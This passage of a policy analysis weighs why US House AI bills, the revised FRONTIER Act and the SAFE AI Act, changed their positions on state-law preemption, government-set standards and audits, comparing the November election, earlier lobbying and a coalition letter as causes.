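| The election changed the bargaining | Drafts that kept preemption until 3 November and then dropped it | Both texts came out 16 days after the election, and Obernolte is not formally on the revised FRONTIER Act |
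| The sponsors borrowed from existing laws and bills | Shared definitions, thresholds or wording | Illinois had enacted audits, and the July bill already required them |
| Voters were paying more attention | Polling memos, or larger changes among members with close races | The share of Americans with AI among their top five issues nearly doubled between August and October |

Several of these explanations could be true at once. The July bill fell short on government-set standards and on protecting state laws, so those two issues need more explaining than the audits do.

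The two House texts differ on standards. Trahan's revision moved away from the letter's first demand, so the letter is unlikely to have guided her. The letter could still have influenced the SAFE AI Act, which meets that demand.

The election is a good explanation for Trahan's change on state laws, because Democrats had less need to offer preemption afterwards. It explains the SAFE AI Act less well, because Celeste Maloy, its Republican sponsor, already had Utah's AI laws to protect before the election, and the sponsors must have agreed on much of such a broad proposal by then.

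The signers' earlier lobbying seems a more likely cause than the letter itself. Several of the groups had publicly opposed preemption since June. House members may have learned from the letter that those groups would stand together, but by then they had little reason to doubt it.

A draft of the SAFE AI Act from August would settle much of the question of whether the letter changed the bill. If the draft already protected state laws and had the government set standards, the letter could not have caused those provisions, though it might still have encouraged the sponsors to publish the bill. If the provisions were missing in August and present in late September, the letter and the talks in the Senate would both be plausible causes. Congress is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, so outsiders will probably see such a draft only if someone in a sponsor's office shares it.
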